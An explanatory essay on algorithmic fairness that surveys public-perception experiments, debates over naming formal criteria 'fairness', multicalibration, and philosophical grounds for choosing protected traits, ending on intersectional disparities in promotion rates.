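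Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", and Srivastava and colleagues describe it as similar in essence to calibration. But calibration concerns what a score means in different groups, and participants in this experiment did not judge scores. The rule also requires money that the bank can divide among applicants. If the bank can only approve or refuse each applicant, the nearest equivalent is a lottery in which better applicants have better odds, and the experiment did not test whether people would consider that fair.

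The second experiment also told participants the applicants' races. When the gap in repayment rates was large and the better applicant was Black, participants thought it fairer to give him all the money than to split it equally. When the better applicant was white, they rated the two decisions about the same. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action. The evidence is indirect, because a difference can be significant for one race and not for the other without the two results differing reliably. If the effect is real, these participants' judgements violated noninterference.

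In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom reviewed experiments on how people share goods and concluded that people object to unfairness, not to inequality as such. The preference for proportional shares fits this conclusion. Many experiments seem to show a preference for equality only because the recipients are equally deserving, so an equal split is also fair. In one study they discuss, children had five erasers to give to two boys who had cleaned their room. The children preferred to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. When they heard that one boy had done more of the work, they gave him the extra eraser.

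### Accuracy, history and politics

People also seem to care about what causes a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning, judged programs that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a program trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time for them, and one trained only on patients of race B was right 78% of the time for them. Participants then rated three systems for both races: one with 88% accuracy for each race, one with 83% for each, and one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

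Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the two original programs were equally accurate, or when they knew nothing about those programs. When the original programs differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This is odd because the system with 88% accuracy for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Perhaps some also doubted that a single system could achieve 88% for everyone. The evidence that participants preferred the gap to 88% for both races was weaker than the evidence that they preferred it to 83% for both.

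The participants also took account of the training data. If the race with the better results had supplied more of it, they rated none of the three systems clearly above the others, presumably because the gap might have come from how the hospital collected its data. If a race did worse despite supplying more data, they more often preferred to keep the gap, as though cancer was harder to detect in that group. This study measured equal accuracy, not equal rates of favourable decisions, so it isn't a replication of the work by Srivastava and colleagues, but it suggests that people don't always want equality between groups.

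*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,975 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant made 12 choices between a more accurate program that ignored group membership and a less accurate one that reduced the gap in results between groups. The cases concerned loans, insurance and healthcare. Participants chose the program with the smaller gap 53.5% of the time. They chose it less often when the loss of accuracy was greater, and more often when the other program produced a large gap. Democrats tended to prioritize equal results, while Republicans tended to prioritize accuracy.

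Lima and colleagues found a similar division among 1,193 US residents, about half of whom read about hiring and half about bail. Some read about a program that was equally likely to favour similar people whatever their group, others about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. People across the political spectrum approved of the first program and rejected the second, but they disagreed about the third. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In bail decisions, participants who were not white rated it fairer than white participants did.

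Participants may have disagreed partly because they differed over which groups, if any, society has marginalised. But some participants first read two paragraphs about past discrimination, and this had no detectable effect on their ratings. If the disagreement is about facts, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues would suggest, a short statement of the facts did not resolve it.

### What choices between vignettes can show

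Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. A vignette lets researchers change one detail at a time, as when Saxena and colleagues varied only an applicant's race. The results can show that a detail affects people's judgements, but they are weaker evidence that people hold a particular criterion of fairness, because people's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are given.

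In a survey on accuracy by Srivastava and colleagues, participants chose among three programs. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% of women and 92% of men, and the third for 86% of both. More people chose the first when the program predicted cancer than when it predicted flu symptoms, and the researchers concluded that accuracy matters more than equality when the stakes are high. But the third program was less accurate for both sexes than either of the others, so someone could care a great deal about inequality and still reject it.

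The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. Srivastava and colleagues asked which program was more "discriminatory", a word that suggests differences between groups, while Saxena and colleagues asked what was "fair". The participants also had nothing at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that people might judge differently if the program were deciding about them. Vignettes are especially poor at testing people's views about procedure, because reading that an applicant had no right of appeal is very different from being refused a loan and having nobody to ask why.

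Even a perfect survey would show only what people think is fair. Srivastava and colleagues therefore call their work descriptive ethics, as distinct from arguments about what people ought to think. Majorities can be wrong, as they have been about who should be allowed to vote. Survey results can still be evidence that a criterion doesn't match the everyday meaning of "fairness", and that the people affected may reject a system that satisfies it.

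These experiments also do not compare countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that the data on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness come almost entirely from Western democracies. Research on dividing goods suggests that this matters, because people's preferences among fairness principles vary with culture as well as with the case they are judging. The American divisions over race and party may not appear in countries with a different history, where people may instead divide over other things, such as caste or religion.

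## Whether the formal criteria should be called fairness

If a bank's program satisfies demographic parity, the bank can say that its approval rates are equal across groups, and anyone with the figures can check this. Calling its lending fair suggests that applicants have no grounds for complaint, even though the bank could have equalised the rates by approving applicants at random. For this reason, some researchers think the formal criteria should not be called "fairness". Others think the word needs exact definitions, or that it should describe something larger than a program.

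### A charged word for a statistical idea

In the online discussion described earlier, another participant raised an objection of this kind to the proposal for permitted inputs, under which race should make no further difference once a lender has considered income. The participant complained that the proposal renamed statistical independence, which was already well defined, with a vague and political word. A well-fitted program will ignore race anyway if race doesn't help predict repayment once income is known, and if race does help, the condition makes the lender discard information. The objector preferred to make moral adjustments after the prediction, as in the suggestion of open subsidies.

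The proposal's author replied that the word came from the research under discussion, and that the test gave companies a practical way to show that an opaque program is unbiased. Proving that such a program predicts perfectly is hard, but checking that race has no further effect is much easier. The author singled out race partly because of the law and partly because people had historically given race more weight than its predictive value justified.

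This argument is a better reason to use the test than to call it a test of fairness. The company could report that race made no difference among applicants with the same income. Calling that result fairness adds the claim that income is an acceptable basis for lending, which the test doesn't measure.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, warn that technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "curiosity" for a training technique or "reading comprehension" for a task, bring in associations that nobody has argued for. Fairness is one of their examples. They object that researchers use "fairness", "opportunity" and "discrimination" for simple statistics of a program's predictions, and borrow "disparate impact" from a complex legal doctrine to name an equation. Researchers may then forget that the technical meanings differ from the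 original ones, and policymakers may think that building ethics into a program is easier than it is. But Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

An example in *Formalizing Fairness*, an article in Communications of the ACM, shows how calling a formal criterion "fairness" can mislead. The computer scientist Emma Pierson imagines a healthcare provider choosing between two programs. One is accurate for 40% of Black patients and 40% of white patients, and the other for 60% of Black patients and 80% of white patients. If fairness means equal accuracy, the first program is fairer, though it is worse for both groups. Saying that the first program has a smaller gap in accuracy would describe the same fact without suggesting a reason to choose it.

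Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who has proposed fairness criteria, is uneasy about the word "fairness". He expects that as the field matures, researchers will speak less about fairness in general and more about particular disparities and how to remove them. *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* is harsher, criticizing researchers for promising to say precisely what unfairness is and then listing possible formulas in place of a definition, so that "math creates ethics". A list of formulas can't replace an argument for one of them, but it can help someone who has such an argument state its conclusion exactly.

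### The example of cryptography

Omer Reingold, who directs a research collaboration on the theory of algorithmic fairness, defends exact definitions by comparing fairness with secrecy. "Secret" was also an ordinary English word, and cryptographers found many ways to define it formally, with different meanings. He argues that a company says very little when it calls its software secure, private or fair without defining the term. A formal definition lets researchers prove whether the software meets it, and they can then translate the definition back into plain English so that users and policymakers can debate it.

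The comparison holds for checking claims. Favier could refute Teuber and Beckert's claim about restricted information flow because they had stated exactly what they meant. If they had claimed only that their condition made programs fairer, no counterexample could have refuted the claim.

The comparison with cryptography is less convincing as a defence of the name "fairness". Under the strictest definition of secrecy, an encrypted text is statistically independent of the message, so an eavesdropper who sees the text learns nothing about the message. Demographic parity has the same mathematical form, with the decision in place of the encrypted text and the applicant's group in place of the message. This independence is all that the sender of a secret message wants, but a loan applicant wants more than a decision that conceals her group, since a bank could give her that by tossing a coin.

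Cryptographers can also rank many of their definitions by strength. A system that meets the strictest definition of secrecy also meets the weaker one, under which no feasible computation could extract anything about the message. A customer who isn't sure which guarantee is necessary can ask for the stronger one. A court can't avoid choosing between fairness criteria this way. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no system can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, so the court has to decide which matters more without help from either definition.

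Katrina Ligett, another member of the collaboration, adds that we can say how much privacy one person has without knowing how a program handles anyone else's data, but we can often judge a person's treatment unfair only by comparing it with other people's. Fairness can still be defined exactly, since an equation can compare two groups, but the need for comparison makes the guarantee less personal, which is part of Long's objection to equal false positive rates.

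### One concept or several

Reingold expects "fairness" to need many technical definitions. Deborah Hellman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that "algorithmic fairness" has no special moral meaning. She says the phrase refers to debates about whether it is fair, in the ordinary sense, to use a given program in a given way. On this view, a formal criterion is a proposed answer to a moral question and may be wrong.

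A critic who says that a program satisfies equalized odds but is unfair contradicts herself if "fair" is just a label for equalized odds. If Hellman is right, she may be correct, and anyone who disagrees needs a moral argument. The same distinction affects how to interpret the theorems about conflicting criteria. Green and Hu, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, say that calling such a conflict an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems rule out certain combinations of statistics, which makes fairness impossible only if fairness requires one of those combinations, as Hedden, for one, denies.

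Hellman thinks that scholars often talk past one another because they don't say what they take fairness to require. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute this more to differences between disciplines. They found that several fields use the word for ideas that sometimes overlap and sometimes are only related.

| Field | What "fair" tends to concern |
|---|---|
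| Philosophy | What is morally right, or what people could agree to |
| Law | Proper procedure, and decisions that avoid forbidden grounds |
| Social science | Power, institutions and the opportunities people have |
| Mathematics and computer science | A formal property of a division, a vote or a prediction |

The word "algorithm" is ambiguous too. In a standard computer science textbook, it means a well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it for the overall process of using a computer to do something, including people's choices about what the computer should do. Two people who ask whether a court's algorithm is fair may therefore mean different things by both "algorithm" and "fair".

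Mulligan and colleagues trace part of the COMPAS quarrel to such confusion. They observe that ProPublica and Northpointe agreed about how the program performed but disagreed about what fairness requires in criminal justice. Legislatures that adopted risk scores had another concern, the prejudices of human judges. Interviews by the sociologist Angèle Christin suggest that officers' judgment also shaped the scores, since some probation officers adjusted what they entered into risk-assessment tools until they got the score they thought a defendant should have. Mulligan and colleagues respond to the confusion with a set of questions rather than a single definition. These include whom fairness should protect, what it should provide, and whether it concerns a program's output or the whole justice system.

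We can estimate how much of the COMPAS dispute was verbal by restating it without the word "fairness". If ProPublica had spoken only of unequal errors, and Northpointe only of scores with equal meaning, they would not have seemed to contradict each other. But a court would still have had to decide whether to keep using COMPAS, and the two would presumably have given different advice. So the shared word caused some of the confusion, but there was also a real disagreement, and "what does fairness require here?" is a natural way to state it. That favours Hellman's view, though Mulligan and colleagues' questions would help the parties find where they differ.

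### Criteria as measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, suggest a way to keep the word "fairness" without assuming that a formula captures it. Social scientists often study constructs they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and infer them from things they can observe, such as income. They then have to establish the measurement's validity by showing that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Income alone, for example, would understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

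Programs that make decisions also depend on such substitutes. Some American hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting who will cost the most, on the assumption that the costliest patients have the greatest needs. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have solved the problem. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a similar example of an employer that uses past salary to measure the quality of employees and so carries existing pay gaps into its decisions.

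Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct, and each formal criterion as an attempt to measure it. On this view, anyone who uses a criterion must defend its validity, which means asking whether its results look plausible, whether it captures everything relevant, and what happens when people act on it. The coin-tossing bank gets a perfect result for demographic parity. This result correctly shows that approval rates are equal, but few people would find it plausible as a verdict on the bank's fairness.

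This approach separates disputes about measurement from disputes about values. People who agree that wrongful detentions should burden two groups equally might still argue about whether to count detentions or days in jail, and evidence could help settle that argument. People who disagree about whether it matters more that errors are equal or that scores mean the same thing for both groups have different values. Jacobs and Wallach think that most debates about fairness definitions are about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most.

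A researcher can validate a new measure of socioeconomic status by checking whether it agrees with established ones, but fairness has no established measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach accept this, and ask only that researchers say which understanding of fairness they are measuring. But then a criterion can be valid only for that understanding, and a careful author would name it, for instance as "equality of wrongful detentions", whenever the word "fair" alone might mislead.

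A measurement of fairness also depends on how the outcome is measured. COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest innocent people more often in one group, or overlook more crimes in another, its error rates could be equal for arrests and unequal for crimes. Jacobs and Wallach warn that once a program is labeled "fair", people may adopt it without examining such problems.

Some of these problems can be tested for statistically. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes testing whether a program predicts its intended outcome better than outcomes it should not be predicting. A program that chooses patients for extra care might fail if it predicted their costs better than their health. Passing would be evidence that the program measures the right thing, but would not settle how the hospital should share out the extra care.

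### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan describes writing the textbook with Barocas and Hardt as an exercise in disillusionment. He doubts that better measurement of programs would be enough, and argues that asking whether a program is fair is effectively a category error. He begins by asking whether it would have been just to keep using COMPAS if ProPublica had investigated it and found no racial disparity.

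Several objections would remain:

- Detaining people for crimes they might commit may fail to respect them as responsible agents.
- Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores.
- Jailing many people from one neighbourhood also harms others who live there.
- A risk score may make a bad system tolerable enough to put off deeper reform.

Narayanan argues that these objections deserve debate and that an investigation of racial disparities leaves them out, though he doesn't claim that all of them succeed. Most of the objections could be raised on behalf of any defendant, regardless of what happens to anyone else.

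Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. A product that predicts no better than a random number generator may pass the bias audit for that very reason. Candidates still have to perform for a machine. They are mostly applying for jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom for the kind of job held by the people who build the software. This burden falls mainly on people with lower incomes, which the formal criteria don't measure because each applies to only one system at a time.

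Appeals are similarly neglected. In the Netherlands, a scandal over an automated system used to accuse people of welfare fraud brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan thinks campaigners have found it much harder to get organisations to offer meaningful appeals than to get them to fix statistical disparities. Appeals need staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff. Some vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print that requires a human to make the final decision.

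The charge of a category error rests on two readings of "Can this algorithm be fair?" If the question is about a program's statistical properties, the answer reveals little about what happens to people. If it is about the whole decision-making system, including the officials who use the program, nobody can answer it by studying the program alone. Narayanan cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An auditor who had only the program could not have found the statewide disparity.

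Narayanan adds that no definition can settle how much disparity is acceptable. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Someone could devise a fairness criterion to support almost any view of how much the company should do to make up for past injustice. Narayanan thinks this question should be settled through democratic politics, and criticises researchers for treating disputes about redistribution as technical problems.

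The thought experiment refutes the view that a program without disparities must be just, but it doesn't show that "fair" can never describe a program. People call a coin fair when heads and tails are equally likely, without concluding that every use of the coin is fair. Narayanan also lists cases in which finding discrimination in a program led to changes. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased by sex, and British police altered a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. In these cases, people learned something important about a larger system by examining the program.

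In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair the essay with a chapter by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face. Mitchell agrees that no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair", but still considers making algorithms fair a morally important aim. These views are compatible if fairness comes in degrees. Even if a hospital can't make its whole system just, it may have good reason to stop its program from underestimating the needs of Black patients.

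Narayanan argues that the formal criteria are at best diagnostics, which may reveal that a wider system discriminates, and that nobody should treat them as constraints a program has to satisfy. A court that used them as diagnostics and found unequal false positive rates would look for the cause in the arrest records, the cut-off or the judges' use of the scores. If it treated equal rates as a constraint, it could simply change some white defendants' labels and look no further. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 ICML tutorial, warns that nearly all the prominent definitions can have serious adverse consequences when designers use them as objectives. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook that Narayanan co-wrote, argues that technical fixes are only a small fraction of the possible remedies for unfairness. For example, an employer that receives few applications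 from one group could recruit more widely without changing its program.

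## Why the protected inputs are chosen outside the system

Every formal criterion takes the protected input, G, as given. In the loan examples, we assumed that a bank protects sex, race or age. We could not have derived that choice from the mathematics or the data.

1. A decision rule that depends on none of its inputs gives everyone the same decision, or the same chance of one. A rule that tells people apart must let some inputs count.
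2. The formal criteria apply to every input in the same way. "Protected" is a label that somebody attaches to an input before using the formula.
3. Data can show which inputs predict an outcome, but not which of them a decision-maker may use.
4. The label therefore rests on a judgement about which differences between people should count, and this judgement has to come from outside the formulas and the data.

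If a bank required noninterference for every input at once, it would have to give every applicant the same decision. We can get from any applicant to any other by changing one input at a time, and no single change may alter the decision. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, quotes Benjamin Eidelson's remark that one "cannot discriminate on no basis at all", where "discriminate" has the neutral sense of telling things apart.

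The second step replaces race with shoe size. Noninterference becomes P(size 38, u) = P(size 44, u), and a tool such as Joana could prove it in the same way. If people with large feet repay less often, equal error rates and equal precision conflict for them too. Nobody would call this a fairness problem. Shoe size correlates with sex, so a bank that favoured size 44 would mostly favour men, but this matters only to someone who has already decided to protect sex. Foran makes the same point about height, which the law protects only where it is connected with sex.

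Hedden's example of coins and rooms relies on the fact that the formulas apply to rooms as well as to races. Some philosophers object that real social groups are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone think that we can have reasons to care about a program's lower accuracy for a disadvantaged group because past injustice caused it. They may be right, but none of the formulas includes a term for injustice.

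The third step is harder to accept, because data on wages, housing or arrests might seem to show which groups need protection. A program could fill in G if it were instructed to protect any trait when people who have it earn a fifth less than average. But whoever wrote that instruction decided that low earnings call for protection. The instruction also has odd results. Sangiuliano points out in the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination* that low intelligence goes with deprivation, yet it seems wrong to call a university discriminatory for selecting on intelligence.

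People can give reasons for protecting race and not shoe size, and historical facts bear on those reasons, so the choice isn't arbitrary just because it is made outside the system. But a proof that a program satisfies noninterference for race doesn't show that race was the right input to protect.

### Searching for badly served groups

Perhaps a program could search for the groups it serves badly, so that nobody would need to write a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method of this kind, multicalibration, to prevent a form of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. In the bank's trial, for example, 260 of the 400 applicants in group B repaid. A program could score all 400 at 65%, which would be calibrated for the group, but with a cut-off of 86% none of them would get a loan. Suppose that 200 of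 them own homes and 180 of those repaid, compared with 80 of the 200 tenants. The homeowners would be refused even though their repayment rate, 90%, is above the cut-off.

The method starts with a family C of groups and a tolerance α. Leaving aside some small exceptions, it requires

|Pr(Y = 1 | score = v, member of S) − v| ≤ α for every group S in C and every score v.

The learning procedure looks for a group and a score that violate this condition, moves those people's scores towards the rate at which they actually repay, and repeats until it finds no violation. If C includes homeowners in group B, it raises their score to about 90%, and the bank can lend to them. Nobody had to suspect beforehand that the program was scoring these people too low. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that the correction barely reduces accuracy.

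But someone has to choose which groups C includes. Since no imperfect program can be calibrated for every possible group, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit C to groups that a fairly simple computation can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes, and that make up at least a fixed share of the population. A minority below that share, or a group defined by something nobody recorded, has no guarantee of its own.

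In practice, the families of groups have been small. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a leading method used at most three attributes (race or ethnicity, gender and type of insurance), giving roughly 14 to 28 combined groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a fixed collection of groups based on labels and attributes already in the data. According to *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), users typically specify as many groups "as they can conceive".

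*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Meta that comes closer to working without a list of groups. Users name protected features, such as age and country, and the method finds the combinations of values for which predictions are off. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. Tax and colleagues wanted to spare users the work of defining groups, partly because the definitions change with law, policy and ethics. Naming features is easier, but it is still a choice about what to protect. A company could avoid that choice by naming every feature it has, but it would then have a general method for improving predictions, which is all some users want.

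Somebody also has to decide which errors matter. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues look for miscalibration, while Kearns and colleagues search large families of groups for unequal approval or error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend their choice with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate test may produce more false positives in that group, and understating a real risk to equalise the errors would help nobody. But they also accept that past discrimination may have lowered a group's salaries, and that preferential treatment may then be right. The search procedure can't determine which of these cases a given loan program resembles.

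Even a perfect search would not replace the list of protected inputs, because multicalibration doesn't restrict how a program uses its inputs. A bank could use race openly and satisfy multicalibration for every group in the family if its scores were accurate. Someone who thinks race should not affect lending would still object.

### Learning who counts as similar

Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, makes the choice through a measure of how similar people are instead of a list of protected inputs. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to this measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They don't leave it to the company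 making the decisions, because their approach assumes that the company may not be trustworthy.

Dwork and colleagues also consider learning the similarity measure. They think that existing machine learning techniques could compare people within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. A panel of experts could provide that insight. Because experts are expensive, the technical problem is to approximate their measure with as few questions as possible. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) develops this idea, assuming a "human fairness arbiter" who can judge how similar people are. The method collects the arbiter's judgements of how much people differ from a few representative individuals, then extends them to people the arbiter has never seen.

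The arbiter must be qualified and fair-minded, so someone has to decide who meets that description. Suppose two job applicants differ only in that one took three years off to care for children. A panel of managers might rate the distance between them as 0.4, and a panel of parents might rate it as 0.05. If the applicant without the gap has a 70% chance of an interview, the managers' measure allows the other's chance to be as low as 30%, while the parents' measure requires at least 65%. A learning method can reproduce either measure. If the two panels were combined, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

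*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests consulting sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the subject of the decision. Their knowledge would help with disputes such as whether a career break affects later performance, but less with whether an employer should bear the cost if it does. Dwork and colleagues quote an economist who observes that philosophers define equality of opportunity as making people's well-being independent of their irrelevant characteristics, and disagree mainly about which characteristics are irrelevant.

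### Asking a language model

The abilities of capable language models seem to contradict the claim that the protected inputs must be chosen outside the system. When asked which inputs a lender should protect, a model trained on a great deal of writing about discrimination can list race, sex, religion and disability, explain the reasons, and perhaps suggest a trait that a committee would have missed.

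Researchers have already automated related tasks. *Bias Ahead* (2026) presents a program that predicts which prompts are sensitive, meaning more likely to lead a language model to a biased or inadequate answer. But the program learned from 12,801 prompts, across seven themes, that the researchers had sorted into sensitive and non-sensitive. *GenFair* (2025) tests language models using a list of attributes that its researchers wrote themselves. The list includes occupation, social status and economic conditions as well as religion and ethnicity, so a model that answered a teacher and a lawyer in different tones could fail.

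A general-purpose model might produce a better list of protected inputs, but the values behind it would still come from outside the formula, through the model's training data and its developers' choices about how to train it. More importantly, a good answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. Suppose the model recommends adding poverty to the list, and the bank's customers, shareholders and regulator disagree about whether to do so. The model's reasoning may be better than theirs, but someone still has to decide whether the recommendation binds the bank, and has to answer to the people affected. Giving the wisest adviser the final say, human or not, would need a separate justification, because knowing more about discrimination would not be enough to establish that authority.

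### Reasons for protecting a trait

People choosing protected inputs can draw on a large literature in law and philosophy. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, sorts the usual reasons for protecting a trait into four kinds: people can't change it, it is irrelevant to the task, it marks a socially recognised group, and people with it have suffered disadvantage. The table applies these reasons to four traits.

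| | Religion | Age | Poverty | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can't change it | No | Yes | Often | Partly |
| Irrelevant to the task | Usually | Often not | Not for loans | Usually |
| Socially salient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Disadvantage | For some religions | For some ages | Yes | For unattractive people |

Immutability fits race well but doesn't fit religion, since people convert or lose their faith. A common fix is to add traits that people could change but shouldn't have to. This brings in religion, and probably appearance, because nobody should need surgery to get a job. But it also requires a view about what society may reasonably expect of people. Immutability also covers too much. Nobody can choose their age, yet laws against child labour depend on age. Patrick Shin, a legal scholar whom Wachter discusses, regards mathematical skill as immutable, and employers are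 allowed to select for it.

The idea that traits are protected because they are irrelevant to a decision explains why poverty is an awkward candidate for protection in lending, where income plainly matters. It is less convincing for race, because other people's prejudice can make race relevant. Sangiuliano describes a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race then affects the owner's profits, but refusing to hire someone because of their race still seems discriminatory. Relevance is also a difficult test to apply to learned programs, which can find correlations almost anywhere. If people who like the colour green turn out to repay more reliably, liking green becomes relevant to lending. Wachter concludes that relevance should not decide what the law protects.

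*Arbitrariness as Discrimination* defends part of this reason, arguing that irrational distinctions are discriminatory, even when unrelated to the classic protected traits, because they ignore people's relevant capacities and needs. That would cover the job candidate whose score depended on a bookshelf. But Sangiuliano doubts that every arbitrary choice is discrimination, citing an employer who hires relatives and another who tosses a coin. Both may act badly, but they don't seem to be discriminating.

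The third reason, social salience, comes mainly from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A group is socially salient if seeing someone as a member of it affects how people deal with them in many areas of life. Religion, age and poverty meet this condition, but eye colour and shoe size don't. Looks are a doubtful case because people treat good-looking people better in many settings, but there is no clear line between them and everyone else. Foran requires both salience and moral irrelevance, and counts a trait as salient only if people widely regard those who have it as unequal. Eidelson rejects the salience requirement, arguing that an employer who turned people away for their eye colour would be discriminating even if no one else cared about it. Wachter also mentions Eidelson's example of genetic risks, which American law protects in employment and health insurance although their carriers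 have not traditionally faced stigma.

The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan argues that discrimination law exists to reduce lasting and substantial disadvantage between groups whose defining traits are either morally irrelevant, like race, or valuable, like religion. The second category explains why the law can protect traits that people choose. The disadvantage need not be historical, but it must affect more than one area of life and be likely to continue. Khaitan would therefore protect looks but not eye colour. Disadvantage is also the strongest reason for protecting poverty, though a lender who couldn't consider an applicant's income could hardly lend.

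Salience and disadvantage differ in whom they protect. Salience covers men as well as women, and members of majority as well as minority religions. If only disadvantage counts, an employer who rejected every member of the majority religion might not be discriminating, which many people would find hard to accept.

Deborah Hellman asks instead whether a distinction demeans people by treating them as less worthy of respect, given their group's history and social position. A distinction can do this even if the decision-maker doesn't intend it to. An employer who avoids hiring women between 20 and 40 because pregnancies cost money may have no ill will towards women, but Hellman still thinks the policy deserves moral criticism. On this account, using a trait can be acceptable in one decision and not in another. Dismissing someone as too old to learn might demean them, even though a minimum age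 for driving demeans nobody. Turning people away from a shop because they look poor is probably demeaning too, but refusing a loan to someone who can't afford it needn't be. Minority religions would have a strong claim to protection where people have long treated their members as inferior.

If Hellman is right, no single list of traits will suit every program, and a designer has to choose G for each task. Foran reaches a similar conclusion by separating the reasons for protecting a trait from the reasons for forbidding a particular use of it. Race deserves protection in employment, for example, but a director may still be entitled to cast a Black actor as a Black character.

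*Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) compares accounts of why discrimination is wrong that are based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. Each explains some clear cases, but they do less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the prospects for a single account are bleak. A designer therefore has no agreed principle from which to derive the list of protected traits. There are reasons to protect religion, age, poverty and looks, and people who weigh those reasons differently will protect different traits.

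### Groups that only a program recognises

Learned programs also sort people into groups that don't fit any of these reasons. Wachter lists dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens", and groups that have no name, such as people whose photographs share a pattern of pixels or who move a mouse similarly. Dutch insurers have charged customers more for living in flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. Some lenders have considered how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters on a form.

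Such groups usually fail all four tests. Owning a dog is neither immutable nor a fundamental choice like religion. The program has found a correlation, so its designer can claim that the trait is relevant. Most of these groups have no history of oppression, and people can't identify with a pattern of pixels or look down on those who share it. A group may disappear when the program is next updated, before anyone could show that its members suffer lasting disadvantage.

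Wachter nevertheless thinks these groups deserve legal protection, because losing access to loans, jobs or education does people the same harm whether or not prejudice caused it. Her proposed ground is "artificial immutability". People can't control their membership of such a group if the company keeps its criteria secret, describes them too vaguely or keeps changing them. Nor can they control it if the program measures involuntary behaviour, such as eye movements, or uses a pattern that human language has no concept for. In each case, applicants can't work out what they would have to do to succeed.

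This moves the question from G to U. Instead of adding dog owners to a list, an auditor would ask of every input whether people can know about it, understand it and plan around it. This test suits learned programs better than a list does, because nobody can list a group before the program has created it. But Wachter thinks AI makes it effectively impossible to meet the standards for good criteria, so a strict version of the theory would rule out most learned programs for important decisions. Control also can't be the only consideration, since a hospital may use a patient's heartbeat to decide on treatment even though the patient can't control it and may not understand what it shows.

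### Combinations of protected inputs

People who agree on a list of protected inputs still have to decide how to treat combinations of them. Suppose an employer considers 400 staff for promotion, 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It promotes 26 of the Black women and 40 from each of the other groups. The promotion rate is 33% for Black staff and 40% for white staff, and it is also 33% for women and 40% for men. Each lower rate is 82.5% of the higher one, so the employer passes the four-fifths test on both race and sex. Yet Black women's rate is only 65% of everyone else's. If the employer had also promoted only 26 of the white men, the rates would have been equal by race and by sex.

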